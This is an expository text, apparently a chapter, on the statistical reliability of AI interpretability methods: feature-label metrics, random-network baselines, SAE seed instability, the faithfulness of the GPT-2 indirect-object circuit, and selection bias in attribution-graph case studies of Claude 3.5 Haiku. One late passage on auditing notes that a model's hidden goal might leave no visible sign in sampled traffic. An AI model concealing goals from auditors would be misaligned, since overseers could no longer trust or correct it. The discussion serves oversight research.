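Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 metrics into one mathematical framework and tested whether each could distinguish good labels from bad ones. They started with a correct list of the inputs that fit a unit's label. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the list to mimic a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they doubled its length by adding random inputs to mimic a label that is too broad. A sound metric should score both altered lists lower than the original. To pass, a metric had to do so for more than 90 per cent of units, both in real networks and in idealised simulations.

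The results for real units in vision and language models included these:

| Metric | Score fell when the label was too narrow | Score fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 (high only if precision and recall both are) | 93.7% | 99.8% |

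Only five metrics passed: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, and two others that also combine precision with recall. Recall fails because the label "animal" gets a perfect score for a unit that responds only to pets. Researchers measure recall when they show people a unit's strongest examples and ask whether the label fits. Most of the other metrics fail when features are rare. Suppose a feature fires on one input in 1,000, and its label covers those inputs and as many again. Half of the label's positive predictions are wrong, but its balanced accuracy is still 0.9995 because the false positives are a tiny fraction of the inputs on which the feature doesn't fire.

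Detection tests have the same weakness when they use random passages that don't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions, although it responded to one programming language, Dart. If one passage in 500 contained web development instructions, a test with 50 random non-activating passages would include none about nine times in ten, and the mistake would not lower the label's score. *SAEExplainer* exposed the mistake by generating texts from the label, none of which activated the feature. That method catches false alarms, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that it favours labels that are too narrow. If the imaginary feature above were labelled "Socrates", the generated texts would all activate it but would not show that it also responds to Los Angeles.

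### A stable average over unstable scores

An SAE's average label score can be much more reliable than the score of any one label. *Sparse Transformer* scores each neuron's label on 20 passages. If a label is right 80 per cent of the time, its score will fall within about 18 percentage points of that figure in 95 per cent of such tests. These chance errors largely cancel out in an average over 100 neurons.

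*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that the average detection score on a small Pythia model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when the researchers drew new examples from the same collection, only 18 per cent of the variation in detection scores reflected lasting differences between features. For simulation scores, the share was indistinguishable from zero. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who selects a feature for its high score should therefore retest it on new text.

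### Random networks as a null hypothesis

Labels can also score well on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored the labels of 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the fuzzing scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. On the smallest models, the trained version scored higher by a clearer margin. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every word.

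The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "cat", and the label "the word 'cat'" will predict it well. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the label score doesn't measure. Features in random networks tended to fire on one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

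A null hypothesis is the uninteresting explanation that a result has to rule out. For a probe, the usual one is guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing against a random network instead, because guessing is too easy to beat. Besides the successful probe on the random BERT, the researchers found that several of the main directions in which its activations varied were significantly correlated with sentiment. This is probably because a random network still preserves some information about input words like "awful".

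The test repeats the whole analysis on B random networks and counts the number k that do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value, which is small when random networks rarely match the result, is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 20 random networks, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better, and their advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over guessing.

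BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. Its advantage also grew towards the later layers. Using more random networks would make the test more sensitive and would mainly take more computing time.

Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the SAE rather than the language model. They started the decoder's directions at random and kept them close to their starting points during training. The labels of the resulting features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE. Each direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, so these SAEs did learn something. Even so, the result suggests that a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

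### Another seed, another list

An error rate for labels applies to the features of one SAE, and a second SAE trained on the same model may learn different features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions, where 1 means identical directions. The paired SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features on a small Pythia model, and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B, a larger Meta model, with SAEs of 131,000 features. On the Pythia model, larger SAEs overlapped less. An older SAE design was more consistent across seeds.

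A feature with no counterpart in the other SAE can still have a good label. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but the nearest feature there was about something else. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature would appear in another SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with different random seeds on the same layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95, comparing only decoder directions. The average was about 75 per cent, but most features reappeared nearly always or hardly ever. Because the seeds are independent, each feature's reappearance rate can be given a confidence interval. If a feature reappears in 48 of the 95 SAEs, for example, its true probability of reappearing is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. The features that hardly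 ever reappeared fired less often, and deleting them did little harm to the model's predictions.

Together, these unstable features covered much the same region of the activations in every SAE, so they were not just noise. Each SAE divided that region differently, however. Training with more seeds would show how much the division varies, but not which division, if any, is right.

A laboratory can account for the random seed by training several SAEs with different seeds and sampling features from all of them. The error rate would then apply to a given model, SAE size and training method, rather than to a single list of features. Averaging over sizes is harder, because a larger SAE may replace one general feature with several specific ones, and there is no natural population of sizes to sample from.

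The error rate also doesn't count concepts that are missing from the list. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features on those activations. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Even if every label on such a list were perfect, giving an error rate of zero, most of the true features would still be missing.

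### When a feature fires and what it does

A good score on well-chosen passages establishes when a feature fires, but finding out how the network uses the feature requires an intervention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when one of the company's models was asked the colour of grass. Their strongest examples looked alike, and both sets concerned the colour green in computer code. Suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second did not change it. But when the researchers asked for the numerical code that web pages use for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

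The team then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features in which only one affected the answer to a given prompt. It asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored the rankings from 0, where the right feature always came first, with guessing expected to average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the examples where each feature fired most strongly, and 0.381 when it also saw which later features each candidate feeds into. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and the groups were deliberately difficult, but the results suggest that examples of when a feature fires can be a poor guide to its effects.

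Labels that describe how a feature affects a model's output can also be scored. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a model produce words related to reputation, although its label, based on when it fired, had a detection score of only 0.6. For such cases they proposed intervention scoring, in which they change the feature while the model writes. The score measures how much more probability another language model gives the label after reading the resulting text than after reading text written without the change. They compare scores only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model produce the same output whatever the prompt, and that effect is easy to describe.

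## A circuit in GPT-2 small, measured and searched for again

Researchers who report a circuit claim more than those who label a single feature. They name a set of components, assign each one a role, and imply that the rest of the network matters little for the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers have since measured this circuit in different ways and repeated the search on the same task, so the different kinds of uncertainty can be compared within one finding.

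### Choosing the right name

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, because the missing word is the name of the person who receives something. They generated prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. In every prompt, two people appear in the opening clause and one appears again as the giver, so the right answer is the name that appears only once.

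A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer. To find the ones responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a prompt containing three unrelated names. They did this for every head and found three, all in the last few layers, whose replacement sharply reduced the logit difference. These "name movers" copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the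 output. Repeating the method one step further back, they found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and then several earlier heads that detect the repetition. They proposed that the model finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains.

The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and Wang and colleagues specify the positions in the sentence where each head matters. Two of the heads make the right answer less likely. Eight others are backups, discovered when the researchers disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because the backups had taken over. A small effect in an intervention is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant in normal operation.

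To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated, or removed, every head outside it by replacing that head's activations with their average over the three-name prompts. The averages preserve what these prompts have in common, such as that a name should come next, but remove the information about which name. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so it kept 87 per cent of the effect. They reported this original faithfulness score without an interval.

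They also found that this score can't establish that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the two opposing heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of about 0.1. To test for missing parts, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared how the two behaved. The gap was small when they picked the heads at random or removed a whole group. But when they searched for combinations that widened the gap, it reached up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original effect. An average over random combinations would not have revealed gaps this large, however precisely it was measured.

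### How precise is the score of a fixed circuit?

If researchers choose the circuit, the prompts and the intervention in advance, the score is an ordinary average and they can give it a confidence interval. Asiaee did this for several versions of the circuit with between 3 and 13 heads. His test starts with a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it. He runs the model on the corrupted prompt but sets the circuit's heads to their activations from the clean one. The recovery score is

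Δ = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted),

where g is the logit difference in each run. If g is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 3.8 after the swap, the recovery is 0.95. Asiaee counts values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The estimand is then

μ = E[Δ(X, S)], with X drawn from D,

where D is now a population of prompt pairs and S is a fixed set of heads.

The scores must be cut off at 0 and 1 because Hoeffding's inequality applies only to scores with known limits, and a logit difference has none. With these cut-offs, 738 tests again give a margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence.

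That interval is valid only if the researcher sets the number of tests beforehand. Researchers often run 100 prompts, look at the result and then decide whether to continue. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. With ten evenly spaced looks at a growing sample, the chance that at least one ordinary 95 per cent interval misses is about 19 per cent. Someone who stops as soon as the result looks good is more likely to stop at one of the misses.

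A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It provides an interval for every sample size, and the chance that any of these intervals misses the true value is at most 5 per cent. The researcher can therefore look as often as they like and stop at any point. The simplest version applies Hoeffding's inequality at each sample size, with a smaller permitted chance of error each time. This makes the intervals wider. After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single look planned in advance.

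Asiaee gets much narrower intervals with a method based on betting. To test whether the true average could be 0.90, the method uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores will be higher. Each score B multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(B − 0.90), where λ is the size of the bet, at most 0.5. If the true average were 0.90, the bets would be fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units would be at most 1 in 20. So if the gambler reaches 20 units, the researcher can rule out 0.90 with 95 per cent confidence. With scores of about 0.97 and λ = 0.5, the money grows by 3.5 per cent per test and passes 20 units after 88 tests.

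The real experiment took slightly longer because the bets start at zero and have to grow. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 for the five circuits. Asiaee could certify average recovery above 0.90 after 102 tests for the 13-head circuit and after 110 for the 3-head circuit. With the Hoeffding sequence, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 tests, and the 3-head circuit hadn't passed after 2,000. After 2,000 tests, the margin from betting was about 0.005.

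These scores are precise, but they barely distinguish the circuits. The 3-head circuit, which contains only name movers, recovered 0.964, slightly more than the 7-head circuit. This is as expected, because restoring the name movers' clean activations supplies the right name directly, whatever the earlier heads have done. The test is good evidence that the name movers carry the answer, but weak evidence for the rest of the proposed mechanism. Because of the upper cut-off, a circuit with a much larger logit difference than the full model gets the same score as a perfect match.

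### Scanning many components

The intervals above also assume that the researcher chose the circuit before seeing the scores, but finding a circuit involves comparing many components. If they compute a 95 per cent interval for each of the 144 heads, about seven of those intervals will miss the true value on average. The heads that look most important are also more likely than the others to have scores inflated by chance.

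The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons, adds surprisingly few tests per component. For a margin of 0.05, it raises the number required by Hoeffding's inequality from 738 to 1,732 per head. Many researchers look for circuits made of edges, which are connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small is usually described as having 32,491 edges, and correcting for that many comparisons raises the requirement only to 2,816 tests per edge.

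Testing every edge that thoroughly, however, would take about 91 million interventions, so most automated searches use a fast approximation of each edge's effect. Researchers can instead search on one set of prompts and then score the chosen circuit on new ones. The final score then needs no correction for the search, but it doesn't show whether another search would have found a different circuit.

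### The same circuit under other measurements

An interval describes the uncertainty in one kind of measurement, and researchers have used many. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then scored the circuit of Wang and colleagues again with different choices for three steps:

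- They removed either whole heads or individual edges.
- They replaced the removed activations either with averages or with activations from another prompt.
- They made the replacements either at every position in the sentence or only where the circuit did not specify the component.

The original combination had given 87 per cent. Other combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit had a larger logit difference than the full model, or below 0 per cent, meaning it gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Removing edges instead of heads raised the score substantially, while replacing activations at every position consistently lowered it. Since Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its edges and positions, the most appropriate test removes edges at specific positions. The median score on that test was well over 100 per cent.

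The circuit's score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the ratio, which in this example gives 2.25/2.5, or 90 per cent. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 75 and 150 per cent, which average 112.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that this second method also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit.

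The score also depended on the prompts. It was higher when the giver was named first in the opening clause ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave...") than when the giver was named second, so the average depends on the mix of the two. The middle half of the scores on individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model has almost no preference and the ratio's denominator is close to zero. With enough prompts, a researcher could put a narrow interval around the average even though the circuit matches the model badly on many of the prompts.

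With some of these choices, researchers are asking different questions. If they replace activations with zeros, they also remove the information that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the components that supply it. If they use averages over similar prompts, that information survives and the circuit can leave those components out. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny network compiled from a known algorithm, so its mechanism was known. One edge carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so it belonged in the circuit if they used zeros but not if they used activations from another input. In earlier work, three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network. All three found the circuit perfectly once the answer key was based on the same kind of replacement as the search.

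Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which its discoverers defined it. If the definition specifies edges and token positions, for example, the test should too. This convention could settle part of the disagreement, but they see no clearly correct method for most other choices.

The method of comparing outputs sometimes matters too. On the network that reads handwritten digits, Asiaee compared three measures of disagreement between the full and simplified versions. When each unit had at most a 20 per cent chance of being swapped, the three confidence intervals overlapped. At 50 per cent, fidelity was 0.674 when he counted only changes in the predicted digit and 0.578 when he compared the predicted probabilities, and those two intervals did not overlap.

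For the name circuit, sampling error is a much smaller problem than the choice of method. A few thousand tests can reduce the margin of error on a recovery score to half a percentage point, but a defensible change of method can move a faithfulness score from 87 per cent to above 100 or below 0. Testing more prompts would narrow the interval around each score but would not reduce the differences between methods.

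### Comparing the circuit with random ones

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests whether circuits have the properties an ideal circuit should have, rather than reporting a score. The first is equivalence, which means that the circuit and the full model should each be equally likely to outperform the other on a random prompt. Shi and colleagues allowed a split as uneven as 60 to 40. The second is independence, which means that once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.

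The third property, minimality, means that the circuit has no unnecessary edges. This is harder to test because nobody knows how much removing an unnecessary edge changes the score. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then removed one of the added edges, which they assumed to be unnecessary. They did this 10,000 times. An edge in the original circuit passed if removing it had a larger effect than at least 90 per cent of these removals. They applied the Bonferroni correction because they tested many edges.

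The name circuit failed all three tests. Two circuits that researchers had built into small networks passed all three, so the standard can be met. It is still strict, because the equivalence test counts how often the model outperforms the circuit and ignores by how much. A circuit that was always 1 per cent worse would fail. A pass can also mean little, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't reveal a problem. Shi and colleagues did not study how often these tests miss a real problem, and with very few prompts even a poor circuit could pass.

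The circuit did much better against random alternatives. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits of a given size and counted how many were less faithful than the name circuit. The name circuit had to beat at least 96 of them for the researchers to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that it beats at least 90 per cent of all such circuits. It passed even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the model's edges. Its discoverers had therefore found something real, but Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of its edges with little effect on its faithfulness, so it was larger than it needed to be.

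They also found that replacing the circuit's activations with those from a similar prompt hurt performance more than replacing the entire model's activations. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Would the search find the same circuit again?

The tests so far all evaluated a circuit that had already been found. Méloux and colleagues examined the search for circuits on three tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights. They used a family of automatic methods that estimate each edge's importance from gradients, which describe how the output responds to a tiny change in an activation. The methods average these estimates over the prompts and select the most important edges.

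To see how much the result depends on the prompts, they used the bootstrap, a standard way of imitating repeated sampling. They drew prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, until they had a new set of the same size. Some prompts appear more than once in such a set, and about 37 per cent don't appear at all. They repeated the full search on 100 of these sets and compared every pair of resulting circuits. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 20 edges that share 16 have an overlap of 16/24, or 0.67.

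The average overlap was 0.561 across all models and tasks. For the name task, it was 0.67 on GPT-2 small and 0.39 and 0.34 on the two Llama models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 in at least 100 bootstrap samples.

GPT-2 small's result falls short of that, but the bootstrap may make the search look less stable than it is. When Méloux and colleagues replaced the resampled prompts, the overlap for the name task rose to 0.88 with newly generated prompts and 0.89 with paraphrased ones. A bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts than a new set of the same size, which could explain part of the difference. Stability is also easy to achieve when the circuit is very small. On a task about matching verbs to singular and plural nouns, the overlap for GPT-2 small was 1.00, but the search returned a circuit with a single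 edge in most of the settings they tried.

Part of the instability comes from the model's own behaviour. Méloux and colleagues also measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, by intervening on it, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was still often about half its mean. With the gradient approximation, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging helps, since over 100 prompts a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of only 5 per cent of the mean. But the search needs a cutoff to decide which edges are in the circuit, and small errors can move edges near the cutoff to the other side.

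Changing the search settings had larger effects than changing the prompts. For the name task on GPT-2 small, three of the seven settings returned the same 20 edges. The table compares that circuit with the results of other ways of estimating importance. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Where the search took its gradients | Edges found | Shared with the 20-edge circuit | Circuit error |
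|---|---|---|---|
| Along a path between the clean and corrupted inputs | 20 | 20 | 0.11 |
| At the clean and corrupted inputs only | 19 | 16 | 0.11 |
| At a single input | 12 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Along a path between clean and corrupted activations | 5 | 1 | 0.10 |

The last circuit shares one edge with the first, an overlap of 0.042, but reproduces the model's answers about as well. The circuit error alone gives no reason to prefer either one. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, the lowest overlap for this task was 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14. That result is less troubling because both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69 per cent of prompts, and there is little reason to expect two bad circuits to match.

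The searches did consistently exclude most edges. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once and collected 330 circuits for a task in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year. Of the 32,491 possible edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and just seven appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. A search can therefore narrow the candidates to a small part of the network much more reliably than it can choose among them. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that the overlap measure counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core of important edges.

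They do not claim that several different circuits are equally correct. That could cause such instability, but so could noise from small samples and rough approximations. Their experiments cover one family of search methods, though they argue that any method that averages variable scores and then applies a cut-off will have the same problem.

### A circuit with a stability guarantee

One way to handle unstable searches is to keep only the edges they find consistently. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs an existing search method 1,000 times, each time deleting a random selection of the prompts. It includes edges that appear in nearly all of the resulting circuits and excludes those that appear in almost none. It abstains on the rest, which in practice leaves them out too.

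This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose each prompt has a probability p of being deleted, and an edge must be in or out in more than a share τ of the searches to count as decided. Then the decision about that edge will stay the same after any combination of up to

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

changes to the original set of prompts, where a change means adding, deleting or replacing one prompt and the brackets mean rounding down. For the name task on GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, which gives r = 9. They corrected for testing all 32,491 edges at once, so the guarantee covers every decided edge together, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

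The certified circuit also used 58 per cent fewer edges than the best circuit from the ordinary search. Both searches used 100 prompts, and both circuits gave the right answer on all 100 new test prompts. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat, because Anani and colleagues tried several values of p and τ and reported the best combination for each task.

Nine changes to 100 prompts is modest. A bootstrap sample of 100 prompts leaves out about 37 of the originals, and a newly generated set could replace all 100, so the guarantee covers neither. Larger values of r require deleting more prompts, and with p = 0.95 each search already uses only about five. Anani and colleagues reached r = 50 on the task about years with the same number of prompts, but each search then used only about one.

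The guarantee is also relative to the search method, so it doesn't show that the circuit is correct. If a method makes the same mistake on every selection of prompts, the certified circuit will include that mistake. Circuit size also still depends heavily on the method's settings. The certified circuit contained 12.9 per cent of the model's edges, or roughly 4,200, while Méloux and colleagues found circuits of about 20 edges using the same family of search methods on the same model and task. The smaller circuits disagreed with the full model on about a tenth of the prompts, so the two teams were accepting different levels of error, and a stability guarantee can't determine which level is right.

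## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported as selected successes

The name circuit covers a family of prompts, so researchers can score it on new prompts from the same templates. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead explains one answer at a time. It presents about ten case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, on subjects from mental arithmetic to refusals of harmful requests. The paper reports interventions that tested many of these explanations, but not how often such explanations turn out to be wrong.

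### Building a graph for one answer

The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is related to an SAE, but it imitates a step of the model's computation rather than rebuilding activations. It takes the input to the parts of each layer that process tokens separately and predicts their output, using only a few active features at a time. Replacing those parts with the transcoder gives a replacement model made largely of features that people can try to label.

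The replacement is imperfect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, tested replacements for a smaller, 18-layer model. The best one chose the same next token as the original for half of a random sample of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which hold the difference between the transcoder's output and the true one, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original output for that prompt. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the method doesn't explain why the model attended to some tokens and ignored others.

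An attribution graph has nodes for the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the likely outputs. The arrow from a feature s to a feature t has the weight

A = a × w,

where a is the activation of s and w is the direct effect on t of one unit of that activation. The weights of all the arrows into t add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature received 5 units from "Dallas" features, 2 from features about states and 1 from an error node, for example, five eighths of its input would come from "Dallas".

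Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. Their default settings typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes and cut by 20 per cent the share of the behaviour the graph explains. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes", such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. They did not measure how coherent the groups are and left readers to judge.

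In the finished diagram, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". A direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had settled the feature labels and groups before measuring these effects.

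These results are strong evidence that the "Texas" features influence the answer to this prompt, but weaker evidence for the diagram as a whole. Some agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic, because the technique holds the features in earlier layers at the values the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in Haiku's output. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the answer, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics.

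### A quarter of the prompts and half of the poems

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify precisely. Their case studies are all successes, and they call this selection "undoubtedly a biased sample". They believe the method revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but describe this as a subjective judgement because they had not preregistered their hypotheses or made a blinded comparison.

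The best-known of the successes selected from Haiku's attribution graphs is a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the last word and the words leading up to it.

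"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in about half of the poems investigated. In each of the others, either the transcoder had no feature for the planned word or Haiku had not planned one. So even if every planned word it identified was real, Haiku could have planned in anywhere from about half of these poems to all of them.

The figure of a quarter is the share of prompts whose graphs satisfied the researchers, so it isn't an error rate either. The share of patients a doctor manages to diagnose likewise doesn't show how many of the diagnoses are right. A graph that satisfies the researchers could still be wrong, and an unreadable graph produces no finding, so it can't count as an error.

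### Twenty successes and the missing denominator

If a team draws 20 prompts at random and explains all of them, it can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 14 per cent. This is the same calculation that bounds a probe's false-positive rate.

If the team needed 80 random prompts to get its 20 successes, the estimated success rate is 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 17 to 35 per cent.

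If the team publishes 20 successes and nobody knows how many prompts it tried, nobody can put a bound on the method's success rate. The same 20 cases could come from about 40 attempts with a method that works half the time, or from about 2,000 attempts with one that works 1 per cent of the time.

The team could solve this selection problem by logging every attempt. They would record the prompt and the success criterion before building each graph, and the result afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, although follow-up experiments can take longer. At two hours each, 80 attempts would take 160 hours, or about a month of one person's work.

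Lindsey and colleagues did report a success rate for one of the poetry experiments. They took a random sample of 25 poems, injected features for "rabbit" and "green", and found that Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. They give no interval. If they tried both words on every poem, that is 35 successes in 50 trials, with a 95 per cent interval of about 56 to 81 per cent. If the two trials on each poem always succeeded or failed together, the effective sample would be only 25 and the interval about 50 to 84 per cent. It is also unclear how strictly they counted, because one of the lines they display among the successes ends in "hare" after a "rabbit" injection. The 70 per cent measures how often the injection works, not how often Haiku plans a rhyme by itself.

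Results from small samples can still be reported with confidence intervals. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran a related steering test on small open models. In each of two models, the intervention worked best at the same position on all four prompts, and Jacopin reports a 95 per cent interval of 40 to 100 per cent for that result.

### A sample of what?

Even a perfect log would cover only the prompts the researchers thought to try. To estimate a rate for Haiku's behaviour in general, they would need a population of behaviours to sample from.

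Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on random prompts. The influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the 18-layer model. They also made the same change in the model and in its replacement. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. This kind of sampling can measure the average quality of graphs, as it can for feature labels. These averages don't give the chance that a published mechanism is wrong, because the researchers picked the mechanisms and drew the simplified diagrams by hand.

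To sample mechanisms, researchers would have to decide what counts as one behaviour. The Dallas prompt is an example of completing that particular sentence, naming the capital of a city's state, combining two facts, and reasoning in several steps. Suppose a team explains 50 prompts about cities in different states but fails on one prompt about the composer of a film's soundtrack. Its success rate is 98 per cent if each prompt counts as a behaviour, but 50 per cent if each kind of question does.

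There is also no agreement on who should draw up the list. A company's researchers might choose behaviours that show off their model's abilities, while an outside auditor might choose dangerous ones. Both lists would probably omit most of what the network does. Lindsey and colleagues say that a large share of the active features and arrows on a typical prompt belongs to "boring" circuits that do something basic and obvious, and that they focused on the interesting circuits.

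A company could use real conversations with users as a sampling frame, drawing replies at random from its records and then one token at random from each reply. Sampling single tokens suits the method because a graph usually explains only one. But many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word, and including them would inflate the success rate. For their random prompts, Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. An auditor could use a similar rule, but the success rate would then apply only to tokens that meet it.

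Ordinary traffic would also contain few examples of the behaviours that matter most for safety. If a model does something dangerous in one reply in a million, a random sample of 1,000 replies has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including a case. An auditor could sample suspicious conversations more heavily and correct for this with weights, as Asiaee does for interventions. This works only if the auditor can recognise suspicious conversations, and a hidden goal might leave no visible sign.

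Researchers could therefore use traffic to measure a success rate for replies during a stated period. To measure one for behaviours, they would also need an agreed way of grouping replies into behaviours, and running the model more times wouldn't provide that.

### Does a finding about Haiku apply to other models?

Trott distinguishes research that describes an individual case from research that seeks general laws. The Haiku case studies are the first kind. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but say they can't guarantee it. Since nobody can draw a random sample of language models, other researchers have looked for the same mechanisms in whichever open models they could study.

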